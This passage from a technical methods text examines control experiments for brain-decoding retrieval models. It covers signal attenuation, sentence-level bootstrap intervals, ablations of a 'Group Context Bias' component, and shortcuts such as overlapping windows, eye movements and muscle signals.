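|---|---|---|---|---|
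| 1 | 48 | 8.6 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| 0.75 | 56 | 7.8 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| 0.50 | 57 | 5.7 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.25 | 46 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.10 | 30 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 0 | 8.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The measured gain is close to the constant-$k$ curve at α = 0.75 and below it at lower settings. Either leak would leave clearly more gain at α = 0.25 and 0.10. The subtle leak is almost undetectable at α = 0 and shows up only at intermediate settings.

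A component can also do harm, which might cancel out a leak. Zhang and colleagues ran GCB on Brennan, an EEG dataset with 388 candidates and a chance level of 0.26%. The better of two encoders reached an R@1 of only 0.72%, and GCB lowered this to 0.21%. When the scores carry so little evidence, the sentences with the most support are usually wrong, and raising them displaces some of the few correct answers. A gain of zero could therefore be a small benefit offset by equal harm, which counting the two separately would reveal. On the intact Gwilliams recordings, GCB corrected 6,826 queries and turned 484 correct results wrong, and the tester can make the same count at every value of α.

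### What a falling gain leaves undecided

GCB's gain falls from 8.6 points on intact recordings (α = 1) to 2.7 at α = 0.50, but as a share of base R@1 it stays about the same, at roughly 20% and 22%. The relative gain is about 24% at α = 0.75 and drops to about 10% at α = 0.25.

Psychologists know this as the problem of removable interactions. In *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) revisit a 1978 article by Geoff Loftus on experiments where the size of one effect seems to depend on another condition. If the lines on the graph don't cross, a change of scale can remove the apparent dependence. Their example is a 100-kilometre drive. Driving 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes if the starting speed is 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes if it is 60 km/h. R@1 likewise has no fixed relation to the strength of the evidence, so equal changes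 in R@1 can reflect unequal changes in evidence.

Two equal accuracies stay equal on any scale, though, so the disappearance of the gain is firmer evidence than the rate at which it shrinks. At α = 0.10, R@1 is 0.6% with or without GCB, still about nine times chance. The gain in mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is also 0.0 points, so R@1 isn't hiding improvements just below first place.

Even a gain that disappears completely has more than one possible explanation, because GCB mostly promotes near misses. The counts below cover the base model's errors on intact recordings.

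| Target's rank before GCB | Queries | Moved to first place by GCB | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | 15,487 | 5,952 | 38.4% |
| 6 to 10 | 5,656 | 634 | 11.2% |
| Below 10 | 18,930 | 128 | 0.7% |

Targets ranked 2 to 5 account for 89% of the corrections. Those ranked below 10 account for almost half of the errors but only 2% of the corrections. As dilution increases, more targets fall below rank 10. In the score model, 24% of all targets rank below 10 on intact recordings (the measured share is 26%), 59% at α = 0.50 and 93% at α = 0.10.

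Any rule that works by promoting near misses will lose its gain as near misses become rare, whatever its reason for promoting one candidate over another. For example, the small leaked bonus uses no brain evidence to choose the sentence, yet its gain falls from 8.6 points to 0.1. A bias towards sentences of a certain size could behave similarly, and so could a cue in the recording that fades along with the brain signal.

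A collapsing gain is therefore necessary but not sufficient for the claim that GCB depends on evidence in the recordings. If the gain survived the removal of all evidence, it could not have depended on that evidence. If it disappears, there could still be another cause. The detailed shape of the curve can exclude some other causes, such as a leaked bonus of constant size, but not a cue that weakens at the same rate as the brain signal.

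A small gain also doesn't always mean weak evidence. Zhang and colleagues tested GCB on Gwilliams recording sessions held out of training, with 7,011 candidates instead of 1,464. Base R@1 was 17.0% and GCB added only 0.59 points, whereas interpolating between the real-donor results gives a gain of about 3.9 points at the same base accuracy. The larger pool contains more competing sentences, and GCB moves only 9.3% of the targets ranked 2 to 5 into first place. On MOUS, the base model reaches 21.7% and GCB adds 6.9 points, compared with an interpolated value of about 5.1. The relation between gain and base accuracy therefore depends on the dataset and pool, and a tester should not use the Gwilliams curve as a standard for other systems.

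### Resampling sentences instead of queries

Treating the test's 71,736 queries as independent would exaggerate how precisely the experiment measures these gains. The queries come from only 123 sentences, or about 583 queries per sentence. Queries from the same sentence share audio, their windows overlap, and GCB gives every window in a group the same bonuses. If GCB fails on a difficult sentence, it is therefore likely to fail on many of that sentence's windows.

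Zhang and colleagues instead use a paired bootstrap that resamples whole sentences:

1. Compute the accuracy with and without GCB for each sentence, and take the difference.
2. Draw 123 sentences at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Average the differences over the drawn sentences.
4. Repeat many times. The middle 95% of the averages gives the confidence interval.

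The comparison is paired because each sentence contributes both of its accuracies. A sentence's difficulty therefore affects both sides equally, which leaves only the variation in the gain.

On intact recordings, the interval runs from 9.99 to 11.59 points, or 0.8 either side of the estimate. Treating all queries as independent and calculating the interval from the counts of corrected and spoiled results would give only about 0.2 points either side. The two calculations also weight the sentences differently, so resampling may not explain the whole difference. Resampling whole groups widens the interval less when the groups are small. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research proposals by language models, has 200 groups of six related comparisons, and resampling whole groups widened its intervals by 11% to 27%.

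Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026), in *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, apply the same principle to text search by resampling whole documents. They also chose their four main comparisons before running the experiment and used the Holm correction for multiple tests. The correction sorts the $m$ p-values and requires the smallest to be below $0.05/m$, the next below $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, stopping at the first failure. In an attenuation control, every combination of setting, surrogate and measure is a separate test, so it would help to name the decisive comparisons in advance, such as the gain at α = 0 and at one low setting where a leak should still be visible.

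### Equal weight for queries or for sentences

For the same run, the gain on intact recordings is 10.8 points in the bootstrap estimate but 8.6 in the attenuation table, because the two average the same results differently. The bootstrap estimate gives every sentence equal weight. The table gives every query equal weight, so long sentences count for more because they have more windows.

Medical researchers face the same choice in trials that assign whole hospitals or villages to a treatment. *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* (Kahan, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives an invented example with six groups. The treatment effect is 5 in three groups of 10 people and 1 in three groups of 100. The average effect is 1.4 if every person counts equally and 3 if every group does. Both averages are correct, but for different questions. *CRT-Estimands Framework*, a set of consensus guidelines for such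 trials, also distinguishes the individual average from the cluster average.

For GCB, the higher sentence average means that short sentences tend to gain more. The choice of weights affects both the height and the shape of the curve.

| α | Gain, equal weight per query | Gain, equal weight per sentence | 95% interval for the sentence average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.6 | 10.78 | 9.99 to 11.59 |
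| 0.75 | 6.6 | 9.34 | 8.43 to 10.30 |
| 0.50 | 2.7 | 5.06 | 4.27 to 5.93 |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 1.06 | 0.74 to 1.44 |
| 0.10 | 0.0 | 0.21 | 0.08 to 0.38 |
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.02 | 0.00 to 0.05 |

At α = 0.25, about 4% of the original gain remains when queries are weighted equally, compared with 10% when sentences are. Someone who reported only the 4% figure might conclude that the gain was almost gone, even though short sentences were still benefiting.

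The interval and the estimate should use the same weights. In the main results, the mean gain over three training runs on Gwilliams is 7.7 points, but the 95% intervals for the individual runs are 10.0 to 11.6, 8.7 to 10.4 and 8.6 to 10.4. None contains 7.7, probably because the intervals weight sentences equally and the mean doesn't. To get an interval for the query average, the tester can resample whole sentences but should average over all the queries in them. The benchmark for a leak should also use the same weights. The 8.4% for a fully leaked label weights queries equally. It would be higher if sentences of unequal length were weighted equally, because guessing is easier in short sentences.

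### Significant but negligible gains

At α = 0.10, the gain of 0.21 points is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but Zhang and colleagues dismiss it as too small to matter for retrieval. Significance means only that the gain is unlikely to be exactly zero, and with enough data even a tiny gain will be significant. Kuehlkamp and colleagues likewise found significant differences of 0.010 to 0.033 on a retrieval score that runs from 0 to 1, which they describe as small.

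A small positive gain at α = 0.10 doesn't contradict the claim. Some of the original recording remains, and base accuracy is still above chance, so GCB has a little evidence to amplify. The claim requires zero gain only at α = 0, where the estimated gain is 0.02 points and not significant.

But a non-significant result doesn't show that the gain is zero, since a small or noisy experiment would produce one too. A better test is to decide beforehand how large a gain would matter and check that the whole interval lies below it. One possible threshold is the gain the subtle leak would add, which is about 0.9 points at α = 0.10, where the interval ends at 0.38, and 2.6 points at α = 0.25, where it ends at 1.44. The comparison is approximate because those predictions weight queries equally, but matching the leak to the larger sentence-average gain on intact recordings would probably raise the predictions.

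### One encoder and one draw of donors

The bootstrap accounts for uncertainty about which sentences happened to be in the test, but not for variation between trained encoders or sets of donors. The attenuation results come from one encoder with one set of donors.

Differences between encoders could matter more than the choice of sentences. Over three training runs, the gain on intact recordings has a standard deviation of 0.9 points, while the sentence bootstrap implies a standard error of about 0.4. Even for the single run in the attenuation test, the paper gives two figures for the gain that differ by 0.6 points, and its counts of corrected and spoiled queries imply a third figure, 8.8 points. These discrepancies are larger than the whole query-average gain at α = 0.25. The conclusion that most of the gain disappears still holds, but a difference of a few tenths of a point between two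 surrogates is weak evidence of a real difference.

The choice of donors should matter less when each query has its own, because lucky and unlucky donors largely cancel out over 71,736 separate draws. If the draws are independent, redrawing the donors should change base R@1 at α = 0.50 by a standard deviation of no more than about 0.12 points. The uncertainty would be greater in the harder test of GCB that takes all of a group's donors from one other sentence, because each draw then affects about a dozen windows.

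A stronger experiment would repeat the whole curve with, say, three encoders and the same five sets of donors for each. The tester should report the variation between encoders separately from the variation between donor sets. Averaging all 15 curves and treating them as independent would understate the uncertainty, because five curves from one encoder don't show how another would behave. Most of the added work is running the frozen encoders on the mixtures, since the two extra encoders already exist from the main experiment.

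## Disturbing the added component instead of the input

A gain that disappears under dilution can have several causes, because any rule that promotes near misses stops working when near misses become rare. The tester can separate some of these causes by breaking the structure that the added component uses while leaving the recordings intact, which keeps the base scores and near misses unchanged. For Group Context Bias (GCB), this structure is the grouping of windows into sentences. If the gain comes from windows of the same sentence supporting each other, it should disappear when the windows in a group no longer come from the same sentence.

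Research on translation shows why this is worth checking. Some translation systems have a second encoder for the preceding sentence, which should help with pronouns and other references. In *Does Multi-Encoder Help?* (2020), Li, Liu and colleagues trained such systems with the real preceding sentence, with random words and with one fixed sentence. On a Chinese-to-English dataset, the real sentence raised the translation score (BLEU) from 18.0 to 19.4, and each substitute raised it to 19.5, so the gain did not come from context. They concluded that the extra encoder added noise that kept the model from overfitting, though a follow-up, *A Case Study on Context Encoding in Multi-Encoder based Document-Level Neural Machine Translation* (2023), questions that explanation. Degrading the sentence to be translated would have lowered the scores of all these systems without showing whether they used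 the context. GCB involves no training, so it cannot help by preventing overfitting, but its gain could likewise have little to do with the structure it is meant to exploit.

### Regrouping the windows

Zhang and colleagues reassigned query windows to the wrong sentences without changing the base scores. R@1 with GCB fell steadily as they moved more randomly chosen windows to other sentences of the same story, but rose slightly when they only shifted windows across the boundary between neighbouring sentences.

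The steady fall shows that GCB depends on windows that belong together. The windows stayed within their story, so they still shared its subject matter and anything else common to the whole story, but this was not enough to preserve the gain.

The researchers suggest that the small shifts help by smoothing over errors in the sentence boundaries. Overlap between windows may also help, since a window that starts near the end of a sentence contains up to about two and a half seconds of the next one and so carries evidence for both. The small shifts also test whether the component relies on group size. Moving windows across a boundary usually breaks the match between the sizes of a group and its correct sentence, so a component that relied on that match should have lost accuracy.

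A drop under random regrouping can overstate what the correct grouping contributes, because the wrong windows add support for wrong sentences. A more neutral comparison treats each window as its own group. GCB then uses the same candidate sentences, threshold and bonuses, but without support from other windows. R@1 is 42.3%, compared with 44.1% without GCB and 52.1% with the full version. The sentence labels on the candidates therefore produce no gain by themselves.

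Single windows also produce smaller bonuses, because the three largest excesses come from one window instead of about a dozen. To rule this out as the cause of the lost gain, a tester can swap windows between groups, keeping each group the same size.

The disturbance also has to affect something the component uses. *FLIP* (2026) tests a component that raises all low feature values in a vision-language model to a fixed floor. The control shuffles a growing share of the features and leaves them shuffled, because the floor acts on each feature separately and restoring the order afterwards would give the same result as not shuffling. The equivalent mistake with GCB would be to swap the labels of whole groups. GCB never compares a group's label with a candidate's, so its output would not change.

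### Shuffling intermediate features

*HDND* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a word-retrieval study by a different group from the one behind the translation study, adds a component to an existing decoder. That decoder, from *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues, 2025), predicts a word's embedding from three seconds of EEG or MEG and the recordings of the other words in the sentence. The new component corrects this prediction using features from two earlier layers of the frozen decoder. The study includes a version in which the added information is mismatched and a version without it.

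In one control, the researchers shuffled the intermediate features among trials from the same person but left each trial's final prediction in place. In another, the component learned its correction from the final prediction alone. The table shows how often the correct word ranked in the top ten of 250, averaged first by word and then by person. Chance is 4%. Gains are in percentage points relative to the original decoder.

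| Condition | Original decoder | Gain, full component | Gain, final prediction only | Gain, shuffled features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armeni (MEG) | 38.1% | 9.1 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| MOUS, listening (MEG) | 14.2% | 6.4 | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| MOUS, reading (MEG) | 24.7% | 5.5 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| Nieuwland (EEG) | 15.3% | 4.9 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| ChineseEEG2.0, listening | 25.8% | 3.8 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Broderick (EEG) | 16.2% | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
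| ChineseEEG2.0, reading aloud | 19.2% | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Gwilliams (MEG) | 16.8% | 1.2 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| LPPHK (EEG) | 11.7% | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Mean | | 4.1 | 2.8 | 2.1 |

The full component beats both controls in all nine conditions, which the researchers take as evidence that the correctly paired features contribute. But about half of the average gain remains after shuffling, and nearly two thirds remains on Armeni. Most of the improvement therefore comes from adjusting the final prediction, which needs no intermediate features.

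Gwilliams and LPPHK are the two conditions in which the shuffled version keeps none of the full version's gain over the original decoder. Li and colleagues write that the shuffled version stays close to the full one there, which implies that recalibration alone can provide much of the gain. But the two are close in absolute terms only because the full gain is so small, so it is essential to compare both with the original decoder's accuracy.

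Shuffled features also do worse than no features in every condition, so part of the drop after shuffling is harm from wrong information. The training objective may increase this harm, because it includes a term that rewards the component when the correct features give the target a higher score than shuffled ones. Training can satisfy this term by making the correct features more useful or the wrong ones more damaging. Comparing with the version that uses only the final prediction avoids this problem and gives an average contribution from the features of 1.3 points instead of 2.0.

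Shuffling features only among examples on which the model gave similar outputs could reduce the harm. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) sorts such examples into blocks of ten near neighbours and rotates the features within each block, so that no example keeps its own. The swapped-in features are then less likely to contradict the prediction they accompany. For GCB, a tester could exchange windows between sentences that the base model tends to confuse.

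### Removing parts of GCB

Zhang and colleagues also removed or replaced individual steps of GCB, using the same base scores each time.

| Version | R@1 | Change from base (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no GCB | 44.1% | |
| Full GCB | 52.1% | +8.0 |
| Each window as its own group | 42.3% | −1.8 |
| No score threshold | 37.8% | −6.3 |
| All but the selected sentences deleted from the pool | 50.5% | +6.4 |
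| No correction for sentence size | 71.2% | +27.1 |

The researchers conclude from the 37.8% that GCB should pool only high scores. But GCB also subtracts the threshold from each score to get the excess. If the version without a threshold pooled the raw scores, its bonuses would also have been larger, which could explain the drop. Removing one step can easily change a component's strength as well as its logic, so it helps to report the average bonus for each version.

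Deleting the unselected sentences gives 50.5%, so GCB's gain doesn't come from a smaller pool. The paper also reports an R@10 of 82.3% for this version, which is hard to reconcile with its finding that the three selected sentences include the correct one for only 57.0% of queries. A deleted target can reach the top ten only because of how the software ranks deleted candidates.

### The missing size correction

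GCB normally divides a sentence's support by the square root of its number of candidates, to offset the advantage of long sentences. Without this division, R@1 rises to 71.2%. The researchers attribute the increase to sentence length, report that the inflation correlates with sentence size (rank correlation 0.27), and exclude this version from their comparison of valid methods.

Length is clearly involved, but the increase may not be entirely spurious. Removing the division makes every bonus larger. For a sentence of 12 candidates, it has the same effect on the bonus as raising GCB's multiplier from 0.7 to about 2.4. On the validation data, raising the multiplier to 2.2 while keeping the size correction increased the gain from 9.3 to 15.3 points. Part of the 71.2% could therefore come from a stronger bonus. This would also produce a correlation with size, since the bonus increases most for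 long sentences.

Stronger bonuses can't be the whole explanation. When full GCB selects the correct sentence, the target is the best candidate within it for 94.7% of queries. When GCB misses the sentence, the target gets no bonus, so R@1 can't exceed the base model's 25.1% on those queries. However large the bonuses, R@1 with the same selections could be at most

$$0.570 \times 94.7\% + 0.430 \times 25.1\% = 64.8\%.$$

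To reach 71.2%, GCB must select the correct sentence for more queries without the correction than with it. It may now favour long sentences regardless of the evidence, and benefit because long sentences supply more queries. Or the division may have been penalising long sentences that had genuine support. Suppose the correct sentence has 16 candidates and a mean excess of 3.0, and a wrong one has 4 candidates and a mean excess of 1.6. After the division, the wrong sentence wins by 0.80 to 0.75.

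The validation data offer some support for the first possibility. GCB ranked the correct sentence first 82% of the time without the correction, and 89% to 90% of the time in similar settings with it. If these figures count each sentence equally, removing the correction may have helped with long sentences and hurt with short ones.

The same problem arises in text search. Long documents contain more words, so they match more queries by accident. The usual correction divided a document's score by roughly the square root of its number of distinct words. In *Pivoted Document Length Normalization*, Singhal, Buckley and Mitra (1996) tested whether this correction was the right size. They sorted 741,856 documents by length into bins of about a thousand and compared each bin's share of the relevant documents with its share of the retrieved ones. The system was retrieving short documents too often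 and long ones too rarely. Weakening the correction by an amount learned on other queries raised average precision from 0.284 to 0.314. A higher evaluation score after weakening a length correction can therefore be a real improvement.

The same comparison would help with GCB. For each sentence length, the tester would count how often GCB's top choice has that length and how often the correct sentence does. If GCB picks long sentences much more often than they are correct, the component is biased towards them.

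### Testing the control on a biased component

The version without the size correction would also make a good test of the attenuation control itself. Zhang and colleagues consider this version biased, so it can serve as a positive control, a case where a working test should find a problem, but they report no attenuation curve for it. If its gain persisted under dilution while the gain of ordinary GCB disappeared, that would show that the control can detect this kind of bias. If both gains disappeared in the same way, the loss of GCB's gain would not be evidence against such a bias. The test would need little computation, because it reuses the degraded score tables and the researchers report that reprocessing typically takes under 30 minutes on ordinary processors.

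The control would probably miss the bias at α = 0. Suppose that, with no evidence left, the component always chooses a sentence with 30 candidates. That sentence is correct for 30 of every 1,464 queries, and a guess within it is right one time in 30, so R@1 is 1/1,464. Choosing a sentence with three candidates gives the same result, so R@1 would stay at chance however strongly the component preferred long sentences.

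The bias might also be hard to see at intermediate settings because this version, like ordinary GCB, depends on near misses, which dilution makes rarer. Gains on long sentences could also offset losses on short ones. The constant-$k$ formula used earlier for GCB roughly estimates the gains to expect if this version's help weakened in step with the evidence. An increase from 44.1% to 71.2% corresponds to $k = 2.14$, which predicts gains of about 22 points at α = 0.75, 12 at α = 0.50 and 3 at α = 0.25. Much larger gains at the low settings would suggest that something other than the diluted evidence was helping, but gains close to these values would not rule out the bias.

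The tester should plot the gain separately for short and long sentences and record the lengths of the selected sentences at every α. A component that keeps choosing the longest sentences at α = 0 has a length bias, even if its gain is zero.

### Weak evidence without manipulation

If GCB depends on evidence, it should help little on datasets where the evidence is already weak. The Brennan EEG dataset is one of these. There, GCB cuts the better encoder's R@1 from 0.72% to 0.21% (chance is 0.26%) and the other encoder's from 0.38% to 0.31%. Zhang and colleagues also shrank the candidate pool, which raised base accuracy but left GCB's effect negative, so the size of the pool doesn't explain the missing gain.

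This fits the claim that GCB needs evidence, but much else differs from the Gwilliams test. Brennan has 60 EEG sensors instead of 208 MEG sensors, different listeners and different speech. It also has 6.7 hours of recordings instead of 56.2, so the encoder may have learned less from whatever evidence the recordings contain. d’Ascoli and colleagues found MEG easier to decode than EEG, but warn that their datasets also differ in participants, tasks and languages. Training an encoder on 6.7 hours of Gwilliams data would show how much of the difference comes from the amount of data.

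Diluting the Gwilliams recordings reduces GCB's gain to about zero, whereas on Brennan GCB loses more than two thirds of the correct answers. Weak evidence alone may not explain the loss on Brennan. The encoder might, for example, give high scores to the same few sentences for every query, which GCB would then reinforce. Counting how often GCB selects each sentence would test for this.

The other case is the test on held-out Gwilliams sessions, which has 7,011 candidates. GCB adds only 0.59 points there to a base R@1 of 17.0%, though the gain is consistent, averaging between 0.43 and 0.77 points across five ways of dividing the sessions. The gain is small partly because GCB corrects only 1.7 queries for every one it spoils, compared with 14 in the main test.

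Here too, several things change at once. The pool is 4.8 times larger and the recordings come from sessions not used in training, both of which should make retrieval harder. But all the test audio appeared in training through other recordings, which should make it easier. The main test excludes such repeats, so the 17.0% may partly reflect the encoder having learned particular passages.

A tester could isolate the effect of pool size by keeping the held-out scores and ranking each target within a random set of about 1,464 sentences that includes its own. This needs no new encoder runs. If the gain then rose to the dilution curve's value at the same base accuracy, the larger pool would be enough to explain why GCB helps so little in the full test.

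## Shortcuts that weaken along with the evidence

Mixing a donor into a recording weakens everything the recording contains, including any cue the model should not be using. Suppose a query is the sum of the brain's response to the speech, $s$, an unwanted cue such as eye movements, $c$, and unrelated background activity, $n$. The mixture is then

$$x^{(\alpha)} = \sqrt{\alpha}\,(s + c + n) + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\tilde{x}.$$

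The response and the cue shrink by the same factor, so a model that uses only the cue will lose accuracy as α falls, just like a model that uses only the response. Both will fall to chance and pass the test. The same can happen when the cue comes from how the experimenter cuts up the recording, as a published word decoder illustrates.

### How overlapping windows reveal word duration

The decoder of d'Ascoli and colleagues reads a sentence's overlapping three-second windows together, each starting at a word's onset. Jayalath and Parker Jones show how easily a network could work out the time between words from these windows. Let $x_i^c[n]$ be sample $n$ from sensor $c$ in window $i$, and let $d$ be the number of samples between the onsets of words $i$ and $i+1$. Both windows come from the same recording, so $x_i^c[n+d] = x_{i+1}^c[n]$ wherever they overlap. The interval is therefore the displacement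 that makes the two windows match:

$$d = \arg\min_{k} \sum_c \sum_n \left(x_i^c[n+k] - x_{i+1}^c[n]\right)^2.$$

For example, if one window contains 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9 and the next contains 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, the overlapping numbers match only at a displacement of two samples. In practice, preprocessing subtracts a slightly different baseline from each window, but the shapes still match where the windows overlap.

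The researchers used recordings of one person listening to about 80 hours of speech. Neighbouring windows shared 90.6% of their samples on average, which means words began about 0.28 seconds apart. The interval between onsets had a correlation of 0.90 with the word's duration.

They then trained a separate model for each of five conditions. The table gives accuracy on the 50 most frequent words, counting each word equally, so a model with no information would score 2%.

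| Condition | What the model receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Joint, MEG | All windows of a sentence, cut from the real recording | 22.3% |
| Joint, synthetic | All windows of a sentence, cut from one continuous artificial signal at the true word onsets | 22.0% |
| Isolated, MEG | One real window at a time | 9.5% |
| Isolated, synthetic | All windows of a sentence, each from its own artificial signal | 5.8% |
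| Timing | Only the intervals between words | 22.9% |

The artificial signal consisted of smooth pulses at random times, unrelated to the speech. It did as well as MEG when the windows overlapped, but much worse when they didn't. The remaining 5.8% may come from the number of words in the sentence and each word's position in it, which the model still receives. The isolated MEG model doesn't receive this information, so its 9.5% is better compared with 2%.

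The synthetic result shows what a model can learn from overlap, but because the researchers retrained the model each time, it doesn't show what the MEG-trained model uses. Other results suggest that the MEG-trained model uses much the same cue. It is more accurate on words whose duration varies little, and its top ten guesses tend to be words that usually last about as long as the one the person heard. The researchers also rebuilt sentences from separate recordings of the same words, so that no two windows shared samples. The original model's accuracy collapsed, even though every window still contained a brain response to the correct word. Retraining on rebuilt sentences recovered some of the loss, so part of the collapse came from the change in input, but the retrained model was still no better than one that processed each window alone.

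### Where else the shortcut appears

Jayalath and Parker Jones tested the trained models on 32 other people without retraining. The synthetic-signal model stayed highly accurate, but its input contains nothing from the listener, so this mainly shows that it could handle new speech. The MEG-trained model did about as well, which is more informative because brain signals reach the sensors differently in each person. Semenkov and colleagues found that their decoder lost a lot of accuracy without a layer specific to each listener. Word timing needs no such adjustment, so reliance on it would explain why a model trained on one person's recordings worked for the other 32 people.

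Synthetic signals also matched real MEG on two other listening datasets. In two of the nine datasets in the original study by d'Ascoli and colleagues, every word appeared for the same length of time, so the intervals carried no information about the word. Processing the sentence jointly helped on all the datasets except these two.

Processing aligned windows together doesn't always create a useful shortcut. Brain2Qwerty decodes typed characters from MEG windows aligned to keystrokes, so the windows could reveal typing rhythm. When Jayalath and Parker Jones trained it on synthetic signals, it identified 6.8% of test characters, compared with 34.9% when it was trained on MEG. Chance was 3.45%. Typing rhythm therefore explains little of its performance.

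### Mixing before or after cutting the windows

Jayalath and Parker Jones did not run an attenuation control on the word decoder. Its outcome would probably depend on whether the tester mixes in the donor before or after cutting the windows.

Suppose the tester cuts the windows first and gives each one its own donor, as Zhang and colleagues do in the running example. Neighbouring windows then contain the same query samples but different donor samples. If the query and donors are unrelated and equally strong, with variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared difference between the shared samples at the correct displacement is

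$$2(1-\alpha)\,\sigma^2,$$

compared with about $2\sigma^2$ at a wrong one. The correlation between shared samples is therefore α. It falls from 1 in the intact recording to 0 when only the donors remain, so the timing cue disappears along with the brain response. Accuracy would fall to about 6% or lower, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the decoder relied on brain activity.

The shape of the accuracy curve might give some warning of this shortcut. Two neighbouring windows share about 136 time points on 306 sensors, or more than 40,000 values. Many of these are closely related, but even 400 independent values would make a correlation of 0.25 easy to detect. A network that matched the shared samples well could therefore stay accurate at settings where a weak brain response would already be much less useful. A frozen network might not match them that well, so an early fall in accuracy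 would not rule out the shortcut.

Now suppose the tester mixes two continuous recordings first and then cuts windows from the mixture at the query's word onsets:

$$X^{(\alpha)}(t) = \sqrt{\alpha}\,X(t) + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\tilde{X}(t), \qquad x_i^{(\alpha)} = X^{(\alpha)}[t_i,\; t_i + 3\text{ s}].$$

Neighbouring windows still come from a single signal, so the samples they share are identical at every α. At α = 0, the windows contain someone's response to different speech, but the intervals between them still come from the correct sentence.

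| When the donor enters | Correlation between shared samples | Expected accuracy at α = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| After cutting, one donor per window | α | About 6% or lower |
| Before cutting, one donor recording | 1 at every α | Near 22% |

The expected accuracies come from the two synthetic conditions, which are the retrained equivalents of these two treatments at α = 0. A frozen model could score somewhat lower under either treatment. The difference between the curves is what matters, because both treatments remove the brain response but only one removes the overlap.

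The donor recording needs to be continuous for at least the length of the sentence plus three seconds. It should come from the same person and must not contain a response to the same speech. If the tester instead cut the donor recording at the donor's own word onsets and added those windows to the query's, neighbouring donor windows would overlap at intervals that don't match the query's. This would give the model false timing information, which could itself lower accuracy.

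The rule for choosing a surrogate therefore applies to any degradation, which must destroy the intended evidence and preserve the suspected shortcut. The reverse test is also useful. It destroys the shortcut and preserves the evidence, as the rebuilt sentences did. For the word decoder, shortening each window to its own word would not be a valid reverse test, because it would remove the overlap but the window's length would then reveal the word's duration directly.

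### Overlapping windows in the running example

The base model in the running example scores each window separately, so overlap between neighbouring windows cannot raise its R@1. Zhang and colleagues also remove training windows that share any audio with a test window.

Group Context Bias (GCB) combines neighbouring windows using only their scores, not their order, so it is unlikely to recover word durations. But windows that share most of their samples also share most of their background activity. If that activity happens to resemble the response to a wrong sentence, several windows will support that sentence, and GCB will count them as separate evidence. The same can happen by chance with the correct sentence.

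This shared background should not favour the correct sentence on average, so overlap alone is unlikely to produce a gain. But the published controls can't confirm this, because both the noise check and the attenuation control at α = 0 replace the input window by window, which destroys the overlap.

Mixing the continuous recordings before cutting them would preserve the overlap. Any gain GCB still produced at α = 0 would then have to come from the overlap or the grouping, because the response to the query's own audio would be gone. The test requires the continuous recordings and the word onsets, which are both public, but not a new split of the data.

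The reverse test needs groups of windows that share no samples. Few sentences are long enough to supply more than a few such windows from one recording, but the test set has 49 recordings of each audio window, so a tester could take each of a sentence's dozen windows from a different recording. If GCB's gain persisted, shared samples could not be its source. The gain might even grow, because background activity would no longer be correlated between windows. Scores may vary more for some people than for others, so the tester should put scores from all recordings on a common scale, in the ordinary groups as well.

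A trained component would deserve more suspicion than GCB, because it could learn to use word timing or sentence length. Zhang and colleagues trained a model that combines each window with a summary of the brain activity for the whole sentence. The better version had an R@1 of 43%, compared with 44% for the model that used single windows, so there is no sign that such a cue helped it.

### Eye movements and heartbeats

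MEG sensors pick up eye movements and heartbeats along with brain activity. Semenkov and colleagues cite evidence that eye activity follows the structure of speech even when the listener sees nothing that corresponds to it, and that the heart responds to the intensity of a story. Mixing that treats the recording as a whole dilutes these signals too, whether it happens before or after cutting, so the tester has to separate them from the brain activity first.

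Let $e$ be the eye signal in the query and $b$ everything else, with $\tilde{b}$ for the corresponding part of the donor. The mixture

$$x^{(\alpha)} = \sqrt{\alpha}\,b + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\tilde{b} + e$$

replaces the brain activity gradually and keeps the query's eye signal at full strength. Accuracy above the input-blind baseline at α = 0 would suggest that the eye signal identifies some of the targets. For the reverse test, the tester leaves $b$ intact and mixes only the eye signal with the donor's. If accuracy falls, the frozen model was using it. The same procedure works for heartbeats.

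Independent component analysis can provide the separation. It splits a recording into components, each with a fixed pattern across the sensors, and the tester selects those that behave like eye movements or heartbeats. Semenkov and colleagues removed such components from the recordings in the Gwilliams dataset, so a tester could save them and add them back as $e$. The separation is imperfect, so some brain activity may end up in the eye components. Electrodes beside the eyes or an eye tracker would help verify what the components contain.

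Semenkov and colleagues' accuracy shows that a decoder can do well on these recordings without eye or heart signals. But they trained a new model on the cleaned data, so their result cannot show whether Zhang and colleagues' encoder uses such signals.

### Muscle activity

Muscle activity is a greater concern when people speak. In *How large an effect would we have seen?*, Adeika and Osuagwu (2026) trained networks on different sets of electrodes from an EEG dataset to identify which of four Spanish words each of ten people was saying aloud. Chance accuracy is 25%.

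| Electrodes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 128 on the scalp | 42.3% |
| 40 of these, over the areas that control movement | 35.1% |
| 4 around the eyes | 62.1% |
| 2 beside the lips | 74.3% |

Two electrodes beside the lips were far more accurate than all 128 on the scalp. The brain's control of speech movements should appear on the scalp mainly between 8 and 30 Hz, but the three bands in that range gave accuracies of only 26% to 27%. The 42.3% accuracy therefore probably comes mostly from muscle signals. An attenuation control on the scalp decoder would dilute these signals along with everything else, so accuracy would fall to 25% and the decoder would pass.

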